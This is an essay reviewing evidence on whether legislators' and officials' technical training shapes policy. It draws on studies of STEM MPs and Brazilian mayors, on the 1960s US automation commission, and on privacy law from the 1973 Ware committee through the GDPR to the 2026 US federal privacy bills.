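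*The impact of a STEM background on MPs' legislative behaviour* (Myers and Coffé, 2021) examined private members' bills, which individual MPs propose outside the government's programme, in the 2015–17 Parliament. Of the MPs with degrees, 17% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. MPs with that background were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on those subjects.

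All else equal, MPs with both a degree and a career in science devoted about 35% of their proposals to it, compared with 25% for MPs without that background. Myers and Coffé noted that this difference held for MPs who co-sponsored bills but not for those who presented them. One explanation is that MPs without scientific training seek out colleagues who have it, to make a bill look more authoritative. In that case, some of the ten-point gap reflects colleagues' demand for credible co-sponsors.

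Among MPs with a degree in these subjects, women had a 72% chance of proposing at least one such bill, compared with 30% for men. Such bills made up 39% of the women's proposals and 12% of the men's. Among men, having the degree was associated with proposing fewer of these bills. Myers and Coffé suggested that women who go into science despite the barriers may care more about it. They also pointed to the subject of the bills, since 38 of the 58 they classed as scientific were about the life sciences, mostly health care, and the women were much more likely to have studied or worked in that area.

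The second explanation fits the pattern that people propose bills about what they know. That would be mildly encouraging for anyone who wants more software engineers in Parliament. But people who care about a subject are also more likely to train in it, so the training may not be the cause. A bill's topic also doesn't show whether the bill is good.

### Brazilian mayors and COVID-19

The pandemic looked like a good test of whether scientific training helps, because mayors in many countries had to act on uncertain evidence, and deaths are easier to measure than the quality of legislation. *When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023) used close elections in Brazil to compare mayors who had both a degree and work experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics with mayors who did not. It left out doctors. The mayors with technical training were most often civil or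 agroforestry engineers.

They studied 98 towns where a candidate with technical training came first or second in 2016, including 44 where that candidate won. They counted deaths from March to November 2020, stopping at the next local elections. In their preferred estimate, based on about 35 towns with margins under 7.5 points, electing a technically trained mayor prevented 103 deaths and 376 hospital admissions per 100,000 people. They attributed this to those mayors imposing more restrictions, such as mandatory masks.

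The first problem is that the estimated reduction of 103 deaths per 100,000 is larger than the average death rate in the towns with other mayors, which was about 80, so it implies fewer than zero deaths. All four versions of the estimate, which range from 81 to 141, are above that average. Hospital admissions have the same problem, since the preferred estimate is a reduction of 376 and the other towns averaged 304.

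The estimate could still be right, because it applies only to towns with near-tied elections, and those might have been hit much harder than average. The worst-hit town in the sample had 261 deaths per 100,000. If the near-tie towns would have averaged 160 per 100,000 without a technical mayor, twice the figure for the comparison towns, then 103 fewer deaths would be a cut of about 64%. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for masks and restrictions in a single town, since infected people come and go from neighbouring towns.

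The estimates for restrictions are less plausible. Dos Passos and Cubillos used a survey that asked mayors about five measures. They estimated that technical mayors adopted 2.19 more of them, and reported that the other towns in the window had adopted 3.92 on average. The sum is more than six, out of five possible measures. For limits on public transport, which a town either had or did not have, they estimated an increase of 1.16, but the largest possible increase is one, from no towns to all of them. The fitted lines were therefore clearly unreliable, at least for this outcome.

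The raw averages show the opposite. Towns with technically trained mayors had about 95 deaths per 100,000, compared with 80 elsewhere, and they had slightly more hospital admissions and slightly fewer restrictions. None of these differences was statistically significant. The method is meant to correct misleading averages, so this isn't a decisive objection, but it means the finding depends entirely on lines fitted to data from about 35 towns, with a further adjustment for each town's state. The margin of error is also very wide. By the usual rule of thumb, the preferred estimate is compatible with anything from about 25 to 180 fewer deaths.

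There is also some doubt about who counted as technically trained. Brazilian job records showed who had worked in a technical occupation, but degrees were not public. Dos Passos and Cubillos searched online, found information for 188 of 401 candidates, and used a statistical model trained on those 188 to predict the rest. With only 35 towns, a few wrong predictions could move the result in either direction. They got similar results with a different definition, based on the occupations that candidates declared to the electoral court. Under that definition, though, the technical mayors were more left-wing than their opponents, so the effect of training is again hard to separate from other differences.

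Dos Passos and Cubillos presented *When Science Strikes Back* at a conference in June 2023. They don't seem to have released a revised version, and their code page for the paper has only the abstract, which gives the same conclusions.

Research on women mayors gives another reason to be cautious about relying on a single study. Dos Passos and Cubillos cite work by Bruce and colleagues, who used close elections in Brazil and found that electing a woman greatly reduced COVID-19 deaths. *Gender and Electoral Incentives* (2022), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, applied the same method in Brazil but found that having a female mayor led to more deaths during at least part of 2020. The two results may cover different months.

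A modest benefit from scientific training is quite possible, and 35 towns are too few to detect one. Dos Passos and Cubillos thought that giving politicians research findings directly might achieve the same thing as electing scientists, and they did not conclude that Brazil needs more scientists as mayors. They cited work by Hjort and colleagues, who found that public leaders tend to change their beliefs when they see such evidence.

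### General education and technical training

Many more studies examine whether politicians have a degree than what the degree is in. People sometimes mistakenly use studies of the first kind as evidence about scientists. Dos Passos and Cubillos, for instance, cite an earlier version of Bastos and Sánchez's paper as a study of politicians' scientific background, but Bastos and Sánchez only recorded whether a mayor had a college degree, so their measure doesn't distinguish a law graduate from a physicist.

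Mattioli and colleagues studied Italian mayors during the pandemic, using elections where one of the top two candidates was a graduate and the other was not. They measured excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what one would expect in a normal year, which avoids relying on local officials to record COVID-19 deaths correctly. They estimated that in the first wave, having a graduate mayor made a town 22% less likely to have any excess deaths and cut its excess death rate by 65%. They found no significant effect in the second wave.

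The paper's explanation is that mayors matter most when there is little central guidance. In early 2020, Italian mayors had little such guidance and could close public spaces and tell residents how to avoid infection. By the autumn, the national government was sorting regions into coloured zones with set restrictions, and mayors had learned from each other. This explanation is sensible, but the paper offers it to account for a difference in the results and doesn't test it separately. The 65% cut is also very large, given that the whole country was under lockdown from 9 March. This is a discussion paper, so the numbers may change.

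Mattioli and colleagues don't report findings about engineers in particular. They treat a degree as a marker for several traits, including the ability to make decisions under uncertainty, and don't claim that any specific knowledge saved lives. They acknowledge that Carnes and Lupu, who studied Latin American legislators, found little evidence that those with college degrees perform better, but respond that those findings concern ordinary times rather than crises.

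Bastos and Sánchez studied ordinary times with a much larger sample, 3,480 Brazilian elections between a graduate and a non-graduate. Graduate mayors put a larger share of the budget into planning and a smaller share into transport than non-graduates did. There was also some evidence that their towns' primary schools had smaller classes and more teachers with secondary education.

Towns with graduate mayors did about the same as other towns on a range of education and health measures. In the last year of the mayor's term, their economies grew more slowly, and more of their young children had diarrhoea. I would not put much weight on these two results, because a study that tests many outcomes will usually find a few differences by chance. Graduate mayors were no more likely to win re-election.

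Bastos and Sánchez's explanation is close to Marshall's. A candidate without a degree who ties with a graduate has probably impressed voters in some other way, perhaps by running a business or a union. On this reading, the study compares two capable people who learned their skills in different places. It suggests that voters lose little by choosing a candidate without a degree over an equally popular graduate, but it isn't evidence that education is useless to a mayor.

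A better test of technical knowledge is whether specialists do well in their own specialty. Nascimento (2023), in *Destined to Save Lives*, a master's thesis at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, tested this on mayors who had worked in health care. Brazilian municipalities run most public health facilities and provide primary care, so a mayor who knows the field can apply that knowledge. Using close elections from 2004 to 2016 and health data from 2005 to 2019, Nascimento found no significant difference in death rates or in the share of spending that went to health.

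This result is more relevant to the debate about technical training than the Italian one, because the mayors' expertise matched the outcome. Marshall's objection still applies, since a nurse who ties with an experienced administrator may bring one useful skill but lack another. Knowing how to treat patients is also different from knowing how to run a health service. The match was closer in a study covered by Nascimento's review, in which Jochimsen and Thomasius found that finance ministers in German states ran lower deficits if they had worked in finance before. But that study did not use close elections, and a state government that is determined to cut its deficit may choose a minister with a finance background for that reason.

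### Lawyers and the interests of a profession

The clearest evidence that a politician's profession affects decisions is about lawyers. In *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law*, Matter and Stutzer (2015) studied American legislators' votes on tort reform between 1995 and 2014. Tort law lets people sue for damages after an injury, and most of the reforms were meant to reduce the number of lawsuits or the size of the awards. About $265 billion passed through the tort system in 2010, and lawyers probably received at least 30% of it, or around $80 billion.

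Lawyers in Congress were 7.3 percentage points less likely than other members to vote for limits on lawsuits, after adjusting for ideology and other factors. In 17 state legislatures, the gap was 6.9 points. Lawyers were more likely to support bills that made it easier to sue.

Matter and Stutzer then checked whether lawyers vote differently in general. They drew repeated random samples of votes on other subjects and found no distinctive pattern. When they looked only at narrow races between a lawyer and a non-lawyer, the gap on tort votes was similar. In a smaller set of state votes, lawyers whom term limits barred from running again were more likely to vote for wider liability than lawyers who could run again. They may have been thinking about going back to legal practice, but a politician who no longer faces voters is also freer to follow a sincere belief.

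Something other than private interest could explain the gap. Lawyers may value lawsuits because they have seen them help injured people. Matter and Stutzer thought superior knowledge was an unlikely explanation, because legal scholars themselves disagree about tort reform. That is a fair argument against expertise, but it doesn't rule out sincere conviction. Whatever the cause, the difference appeared only on the subject where lawyers had money at stake.

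They counted only members who had practised law, not those who just had a law degree. The distinction also mattered when Craig Brown (2021), of Purdue University, compared government leaders across countries. Leaders with professional legal experience presided over about 20% more criminal convictions a year by the end of their tenure, and the pattern held when they were compared with leaders who had only studied law. Brown interprets this as a stronger rule of law, but the effect was clearest in autocracies, where more convictions do not always mean more justice.

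A legislator who comes from the technology industry might behave like the lawyers. Someone who spent 20 years at a software company knows more than most colleagues about how software fails, but may also own shares in the company and have friends there. If they voted on a bill to make software firms pay for security flaws, it would be hard to tell whether knowledge or interest had decided the vote. Nascimento's review mentions a similar case in Brazil, where Bragança and Dahis found that electing mayors who had worked in agriculture, and who presumably knew a great deal about land, led to more deforestation.

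### Heads of government

Studies of national leaders cannot rely on close elections, because there are too few countries. *The impact of political leaders' profession and education on reforms* (Dreher, Lamla and colleagues, 2009) uses data on more than 500 heads of government in 72 countries between 1970 and 2002 to examine which leaders introduced market-liberalising reforms. Former entrepreneurs were more likely to do so, and those from left-wing parties had more success than those from right-wing parties. Former professional scientists also promoted reforms, and did so more the longer they stayed in office.

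As with Brown's lawyers, the leaders' careers were associated with a difference, while what they had studied mattered less. Dreher and colleagues did not consider the effect of education robust because it changed with the statistical method they used.

Selection is a serious problem here. A country in an economic crisis may turn to an outsider with a business or scientific background because it has already decided to reform. The decision to reform would then have led to the choice of leader. These reforms were moves towards freer markets, so whether a scientist who privatises more industries has made a better decision, rather than just a different one, depends partly on values.

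Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, whose work Bastos and Sánchez describe, reduced the selection problem for national leaders by studying those who died naturally in office or left because of a terminal illness between 1875 and 2004. The timing of such a departure has little to do with the state of the economy, so the change in growth afterwards is better evidence of the leader's contribution. They found some evidence that economies do better under highly educated leaders. Like the work on graduate mayors, this study concerns education in general, not technical training.

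### Computing policy

None of these studies measures decisions about computing. Myers and Coffé's comes closest, but 38 of its 58 science bills were about the life sciences. None of them tests whether a legislator with a computer science degree writes better privacy laws, asks company executives better questions, or is less likely to vote for a proposal that can't work.

Such a study would be hard to do. Although Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, Dos Passos and Cubillos had only about 35 usable towns for all of science and engineering, and people who have worked in computing are a small part of that group. The US Congress, with about ten declared engineers of every kind, would provide far fewer cases.

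It is also unclear what to measure. Researchers can count deaths, but they have no agreed way to measure the harm done by a bad encryption law. Votes are easy to collect, but they mostly follow party, and a vote on encryption reflects how a legislator weighs privacy against policing as well as what they know. A better test might be to give engineers the text of bills without the sponsors' names and ask them to mark any technically impossible requirements. Researchers could then compare bills by sponsors with and without technical training. They would also need to record which sponsors had technical staff, because an untrained member with a good adviser may well write a more workable bill than an engineer who drafts alone.

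## Automation in the United States, 1950s to 1966

There are no statistics on how training affects computing policy, so the best evidence comes from particular disputes. One of the earliest was about jobs. From the late 1940s, some Americans who knew computers well warned that automatic machines would soon put most people out of work. Most economists disagreed, and in 1964 Congress created a commission to settle the matter. The forecasts included dates, so they can be checked.

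### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In 1949 a large company asked him for advice on automatic controls. He would have recommended a small, cheap computer that took readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, drove the machinery, and used further sensors to check the result. He turned the company down because he thought such a system would lead to "the factory without employees".

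In 1949, Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced factories to replace drafted workers quickly. He offered to back Reuther whether the union chose to build the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or to try to suppress the idea. The New York Times commissioned an essay from Wiener the same year and repeatedly asked for rewrites, but printed none of it until decades later, when it ran a long excerpt, according to Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*.

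Wiener gave his reasoning in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he published in 1950 and later revised. He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the Depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He expected both clerks and factory workers to lose their jobs, but thought corner groceries and garages were safe.

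In the same chapter he conceded that the timing was largely an economic matter, "on which I am not an expert", but still estimated ten to twenty years. He was less gloomy in the revised edition, after many business managers at two large meetings had seemed aware of the danger.

Wiener's engineering was sound, but his inference from what a machine can do to how many people will have work was doubtful. A post written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, quotes an example of what he left out. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog and the economy still makes only ten of each, a third of the labour is idle. But the same 30 units can now make 15 hot dogs and 15 buns, and if people buy them, everyone still has work and there is more to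 eat.

That "if" was what economists spent the early 1960s arguing about.

### The Triple Revolution

Unemployment averaged about 3% in 1953, when the Korean War ended. It then rose, and after each recession it settled at a higher level than before. On 22 March 1964, four days after Wiener died, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that took Wiener's fears much further. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

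"The Triple Revolution" argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. It cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out those who had given up looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, and expected no significant number of new private jobs in the coming years. It concluded that jobs could no longer distribute income, so the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

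Only two of the 34 people on the printed list of signers are described as working in computing or automation, though people often remember the memorandum as a warning from computing experts. The two were Alice Mary Hilton, a consultant on automation, and Louis Fein, a computer consultant. The rest included the chemist Linus Pauling, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, several writers and a car worker. Economists outnumbered computer specialists, and the most eminent economist, Gunnar Myrdal, noted when signing that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely".

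A White House lawyer replied in April that officials would consider the analysis thoughtfully and that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

### The economists' answer

Johnson had by then accepted a different diagnosis from his Council of Economic Advisers. The council, under Walter Heller, held that people were out of work because households, firms and the government were not spending enough to buy what the economy could produce. Its remedy was a tax cut, which Johnson signed in February 1964 after it had passed through the House tax committee chaired by Wilbur Mills. Neither Johnson, a former schoolteacher, nor Mills, a lawyer, was an economist or an engineer, and both had to choose which explanation of unemployment to believe.

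Most economists, and the government, attributed unemployment to weak demand, but there was no expert consensus. Some economists, such as Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University, thought that automation was destroying unskilled jobs and creating skilled ones that the unemployed could not fill. Ben Seligman, a union researcher who had signed the memorandum, argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that car making, steel and food processing were mature industries, unlikely to sell enough extra goods to bring back the jobs they had cut.

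Heller's account implied that unemployment would fall once spending rose, including among unskilled workers, while Seligman's implied that unskilled workers would still have trouble finding jobs in a boom.

### Who sat on the commission

Congress passed the law creating the commission in August 1964. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a Senate hearing held that July, includes statements from the president of the machinists' union, the chairman of an aircraft company and academics in business and labour relations. In December, Johnson appointed the commission's 14 members, who came from much the same circles. They had a year to report, and their mandate covered only the next ten years.

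| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Economists | Howard Bowen (chairman), Robert Solow |
| Other academics | Benjamin Aaron (law), Daniel Bell (sociology) |
| Union leaders | Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes, Walter Reuther |
| Company executives with technical careers | Patrick Haggerty (Texas Instruments), Edwin Land (Polaroid), Philip Sporn (American Electric Power) |
| Other company executives | Thomas Watson Jr. (IBM) |
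| Others | Anna Rosenberg Hoffman (consultant), Robert Ryan (regional development), Whitney Young (National Urban League) |

Haggerty and Sporn had trained as electrical engineers, and Land was a prolific inventor who had left Harvard without a degree. Three technical members out of 14 is a far larger share than Congress has ever had. But all three ran or had run companies, and nobody on the commission was an academic computer scientist. Watson joined in July 1965 after another member died, and took no part in recommendations that involved computers, because IBM sold them. Reuther, whom Wiener had written to 15 years earlier, could speak for the workers most at risk.

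The two economists had disproportionate influence. Solow had done the best-known work on how technical progress contributes to growth, for which he later won a Nobel prize. The main argument of the commission's report was one he and Heller's council already accepted.

### What the commission found

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It rejected the idea that the country was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete, and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that machines largely determined which workers lost their jobs and where, while total spending determined how many people were unemployed at any one time and for how long.

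When productivity, or output per hour, rises, the same output needs fewer workers, and when the labour force grows, more people need work. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output therefore has to grow about as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less a little for shorter working hours. On the commission's figures, productivity was rising by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, while hours were falling by 0.3% to 0.4%, so output had to grow by about 4% a year.

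Between 1953 and 1960, economic output grew by 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. After 1960, output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commission estimated that, at the productivity growth recorded between 1953 and 1960, another 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

The commission also looked for signs of a technological revolution. If machines were replacing people on the scale that "The Triple Revolution" described, output per hour should have risen sharply. It had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, but much of that acceleration came from farming. Outside agriculture, annual growth rose from 2% to 2.5%. "The Triple Revolution" gave a figure of over 3.5%, which came from three years of recovery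 from a recession, when productivity usually grows quickly.

In a study of 20 major innovations, the average time from basic discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years early in the century to 24 years between the wars and 14 years after 1945. The commission concluded that almost anything able to transform the economy by the mid-1970s must already exist in recognisable form. This was a sensible way to forecast ten years ahead, but it gave little guidance about the next 50 years.

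Early results fit the commission's account better than Seligman's. As demand recovered, young, unskilled and Black workers gained more than their share of the new jobs.

### Public jobs and an income floor

The commission thought that economic growth alone would leave some people without work. It pictured the labour market as a queue, with the best-educated workers at the front. Higher spending would create jobs for people a long way down the queue, but it would start to push up prices before it reached the end. The commission therefore wanted the government to be the employer of last resort for the people at the back. It proposed a five-year programme, beginning with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places, and estimated that such services could use 5.3 million people.

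It also asked Congress to guarantee families a minimum income and to study a negative income tax, which pays families below a set income and taxes those above it. Existing welfare cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a recipient earned, which amounted to a 100% tax on earnings. Estimates of the cost of a negative income tax ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the minimum.

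The commission's proposal for a guaranteed income was close to what the Triple Revolution's signers had demanded, although the commission had rejected their forecast that work was ending. It wanted the income because some people could not work and the country could now afford to support them. How far a rich country should support its poorest families was a question of values and did not depend on how capable computers were.

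Other proposals included two years of free education beyond high school, higher Social Security pensions, a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and federal control of the state-run employment offices.

### What Congress did with the report

By the time the commission reported, the crisis that had led Congress to create it was passing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these annual average unemployment rates.

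| Year | Unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | Recession ends |
| 1962 | 5.5% | Congress funds retraining for displaced workers |
| 1963 | 5.7% | |
| 1964 | 5.2% | Tax cut; Triple Revolution memorandum; Congress creates the commission |
| 1965 | 4.5% | US combat troops enter Vietnam |
| 1966 | 3.8% | Commission reports |
| 1967 | 3.8% | Senate drops a plan for emergency public jobs |
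| 1968 | 3.6% | Congress raises taxes to slow inflation |
| 1969 | 3.5% | President Nixon proposes a minimum family income |

Congress took up the cheaper and more familiar ideas. It raised Social Security benefits in 1967, and in 1968 the Labor Department opened its first computerised job bank, in Baltimore. The states continued to run their own employment offices.

Congress did not enact the jobs programme in the 1960s. It came closest in 1967, when the Senate removed a $2.8 billion emergency jobs plan from an anti-poverty bill. Congress funded public service jobs in 1971, after unemployment rose back to about 6%. Nixon's minimum income proposal passed the House twice but failed in the Senate. Congress settled for a federal minimum income for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972 and a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975.

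Congress most likely let the commission's recommendations lapse because legislators had wanted to reduce unemployment, and it was no longer high. The Vietnam War was also taking money, and by 1966 inflation had become the greater worry. The commission had anticipated this and insisted that its recommendations still held. Legislators could understand computers and still let the recommendations lapse, so having more engineers in Congress would probably not have saved them.

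The fall in unemployment is good evidence for the weak-demand explanation, but it is not conclusive, because the draft took young men out of the labour market while military spending raised demand. Still, private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, although the memorandum's signers had expected hardly any.

### Which experts counted

Wiener himself had said he was no authority on the economics. In 2023, Tyler Cowen objected to Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI and jobs on the same grounds. A person can know what a machine can do without knowing what it will cost, how fast firms will buy it, what they will do with the savings, or what new things people will pay one another to do.

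Members of the commission added signed comments to the report, and they divided more by interest than by training. The three union leaders, joined by Hoffman and Young, regretted that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". Sporn, joined by Haggerty, complained that it gave too little credit to technology. These two engineers were leading experts in electronics and power systems, and automation worried them less than it worried Reuther. As company executives, they may well have seen more clearly how slowly factories change, but they also had reason to want the machines welcomed.

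Wassily Leontief, a Harvard economist who later won a Nobel prize, criticized the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He noted that only two of the commission's 14 members were economists, and he did not think those two had asked the right question. He imagined a commission on the future of horses meeting in 1907. It would have seen steady growth in the number of working horses and in the oats each one ate, and would have advised the government to keep demand high. Horses that owned shares would have done very well, he wrote, but no amount of public spending could have saved the horses' jobs after the car, truck and tractor arrived.

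Leontief saw the issue as how a country divides its income between people who own machines and people who sell their labour. The answer depends partly on facts and partly on who has votes. The panel Johnson chose spent the year studying spending, training and welfare, whereas a panel of computer scientists might have studied what machines would be able to do. By choosing the members, politicians largely determined which question the panel would address.

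### Early or wrong

Wiener's forecast did not come true within the twenty years he allowed in his letter, which ended in 1969 with unemployment at its lowest of the decade. War did not bring the crisis forward either. Unemployment fell during the Korean War, though that war was smaller than the one he had in mind.

Some readers think his predictions were early rather than wrong. Commenters on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, which had called the predictions naive, pointed out that he was describing machines that could replace ordinary human judgment, and such machines did not yet exist. Leontief also returned to the question of technological unemployment, first before Congress's Joint Economic Committee, in testimony that became *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), and then in 1982, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) recounts.

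This reply is stronger now than when the commenters made it, because AI systems do a good deal of the office work that the commenters thought machines could not do. The hot dog example assumes that displaced workers can do something else that people will pay for. Horses could not, and the commission's reasoning shows only that people could in the 1960s, not that they always will be able to.

But officials have to decide when to act. If Congress had believed "The Triple Revolution" in 1964, it would have planned for the end of work just before one of the strongest job markets in American history. A warning that is right about the mechanism can still cause bad policy if its timing is wrong by decades, and the computing pioneers had no special knowledge of the timing.

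### Advice on AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Governments have again turned mostly to people who study work. In the US Senate, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill in December 2025 to collect better data on how AI is changing jobs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) quoted four experts from a July 2026 hearing on the subject, who largely played down the risk of mass unemployment. They came from a business research centre, a think tank, a workforce agency and a group that promotes skills-based hiring. The nearest successor to the 1964 commission is a private body, the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, which the institute hosts with the American Enterprise Institute. Its members come from business, labour, academia and government, and its chairs are a former commerce secretary and a former House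 speaker. Britain has founded an AI Economics Institute with £23 million of public money. In a written answer that November, recorded in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a minister said there was little evidence so far of employers replacing workers with AI. On catastrophic risk, by contrast, the people who build the technology carry more weight. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, based her case for a new commission largely on the alarm of the engineers, researchers and company executives who develop AI.

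## Privacy law and encryption

Governments asked computer scientists about databases in the 1970s and encryption in the 1990s. The scientists' expertise applied more directly to these subjects than Norbert Wiener's had to jobs, because much of the argument was about what the machines could safely do. A committee led by a computer scientist wrote privacy principles that legislators in many countries adopted. But since 1993, governments have repeatedly asked for a form of access to encrypted data that most specialists consider unsafe.

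### The Ware committee

Elliot Richardson, a lawyer who headed the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up an advisory committee on automated personal data systems in 1972. His department ran many such systems and helped pay for others. He wanted to know what harm these systems might do and what safeguards would prevent it. He also asked for advice on the Social Security number, which was becoming a general identity number.

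Frances Grommers, a physician at Harvard's School of Public Health, was the first chair of the HEW committee that produced the 1973 report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Willis Ware, an electrical engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, took over in January 1973. In the 1940s he had helped build one of the first modern computers, at Princeton. Judging by the job titles in the report, only four of the 25 members worked in computing. One was Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written ELIZA, an early chatbot. The others on the committee included law professors, social service administrators, two state legislators and a hospital director.

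Most members felt little urgency at first, and some expected technical fixes, such as better controls on who could open a file, to deal with the danger. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, they agreed that computers were helping record-keepers affect people's lives while leaving people little influence over the records. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973), a RAND paper with the same title as the report, pointed to the concentration of personal information in one place, where people could reach it from distant terminals.

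The committee's answer was legal rather than technical. It proposed five principles, which became known as the fair information practices:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a purpose other than the one it collected it for, unless they consent.
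- People must be able to correct or amend their records.
- Any organisation that handles personal records must make sure they are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

Nobody needs technical training to follow the privacy rules written for mainframes. They put duties on whoever holds the records and don't mention any particular machine, which is probably why they still make sense for phone apps.

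The committee wanted Congress to turn the principles into a Code of Fair Information Practice covering every automated system of personal data, in companies and in government. Breaking the code would be a crime, victims could sue, and judges could order violators to stop. The committee did not ask for a new regulator, because it doubted that the public would support one large enough to supervise every system.

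### What Congress kept and dropped

The Watergate scandal gave Congress a reason to act quickly. Sam Ervin, a Democratic senator and former state supreme court judge who had led the Watergate hearings, introduced a privacy bill in May 1974. It covered companies and state governments as well as federal agencies, and it went further than Ware's committee had on supervision by proposing a board to oversee them.

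Ervin's committee removed companies from the bill, and the House passed a version without a board. President Gerald Ford, another lawyer, wanted a privacy law but opposed a separate board. The two chambers settled on a temporary study commission, and Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974.

Under the act, federal agencies must publish a notice of each record system, let people see and correct their own records, and keep those records accurate and secure. They need a person's written consent to share a record, with many exceptions. The widest lets an agency share data for any "routine use" that it has announced and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. People can sue, but the remedies are limited. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that a pilot could not collect damages for emotional distress after one agency had told another that he had HIV.

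Technical ignorance does not explain these omissions. Legislators had a clear report from a well-qualified committee, and they could understand a proposal to cover companies. Companies objected to the cost, and Ford did not want another bureaucracy second-guessing the agencies. In 1977 the temporary commission, with Ware as vice-chair, reported that the act had not brought the public the expected benefits. It recommended a permanent body to oversee the act, but Congress did not create one.

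Congress has regulated privacy one industry at a time, sometimes after a scandal. It protected video rental records in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of the films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented.

### The lawyers' route in Europe

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, two years before Richardson appointed his committee. The state was building a central computing service for its offices. The law covered only public bodies and created an independent commissioner to oversee them. Spiros Simitis, a law professor in Frankfurt, helped shape the law and later served as commissioner for 16 years.

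Sweden followed with a national law in 1973 and a board that licensed databases. West Germany extended its rules to private companies in 1977. In 1983 its constitutional court, ruling on a census, held that people have a basic right to decide how others use their data. The European Union adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

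| | Ware committee's code (1973) | Privacy Act (1974) | GDPR (since 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any organisation with automated personal data | Federal agencies | Companies and public bodies |
| Supervisor | None | None, though a White House office gives guidance | Independent authorities in every member state |
| Penalties | Criminal penalties, lawsuits, court orders | Lawsuits, small criminal fines | Lawsuits, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

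The United States and Europe learned from each other about privacy. Ware's committee studied a Swedish report on data and privacy, and in 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of rich countries, adopted principles very similar to the committee's. Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, chaired the group that drafted them. Ware would have recognized the GDPR's rights to see and correct data, its limit on using data for new purposes, and its duty to keep data secure.

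The main difference between the European and American systems is that European governments were willing to pay for independent supervisory authorities and let them punish companies. Legal training cannot explain why one system is stricter, because lawyers dominated the process in Europe and most of the American office-holders who cut down Ware's code were also lawyers.

These authorities have performed unevenly. Ireland supervises many of the largest American technology firms because their European headquarters are there, and other countries' regulators long complained that it moved slowly. In 2023 Ireland fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

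### American privacy law in 2026

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, and at least 19 states have written their own. Interest in a federal law revived after the Senate questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018. In 2022 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because California politicians did not want it to override their state's law.

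The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and dermatologist, introduced in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them and would override most state privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Schedule Hearing on Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). Ware's committee had proposed the rights to see and correct personal data in 1973.

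A working group of the committee's Republicans wrote the bill, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). One member, Jay Obernolte of California, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. PYMNTS, a business news site, relayed a Politico report that the draft closely followed Kentucky's law, which does not let individuals sue.

Having a computer scientist in the group did not help it win over the other party. Kerry (2026), a privacy specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought the draft departed sharply from earlier bipartisan efforts and deepened the divisions. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* quoted Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying the draft protected corporations, not people's privacy. Democrats have preferred a federal minimum that states can exceed.

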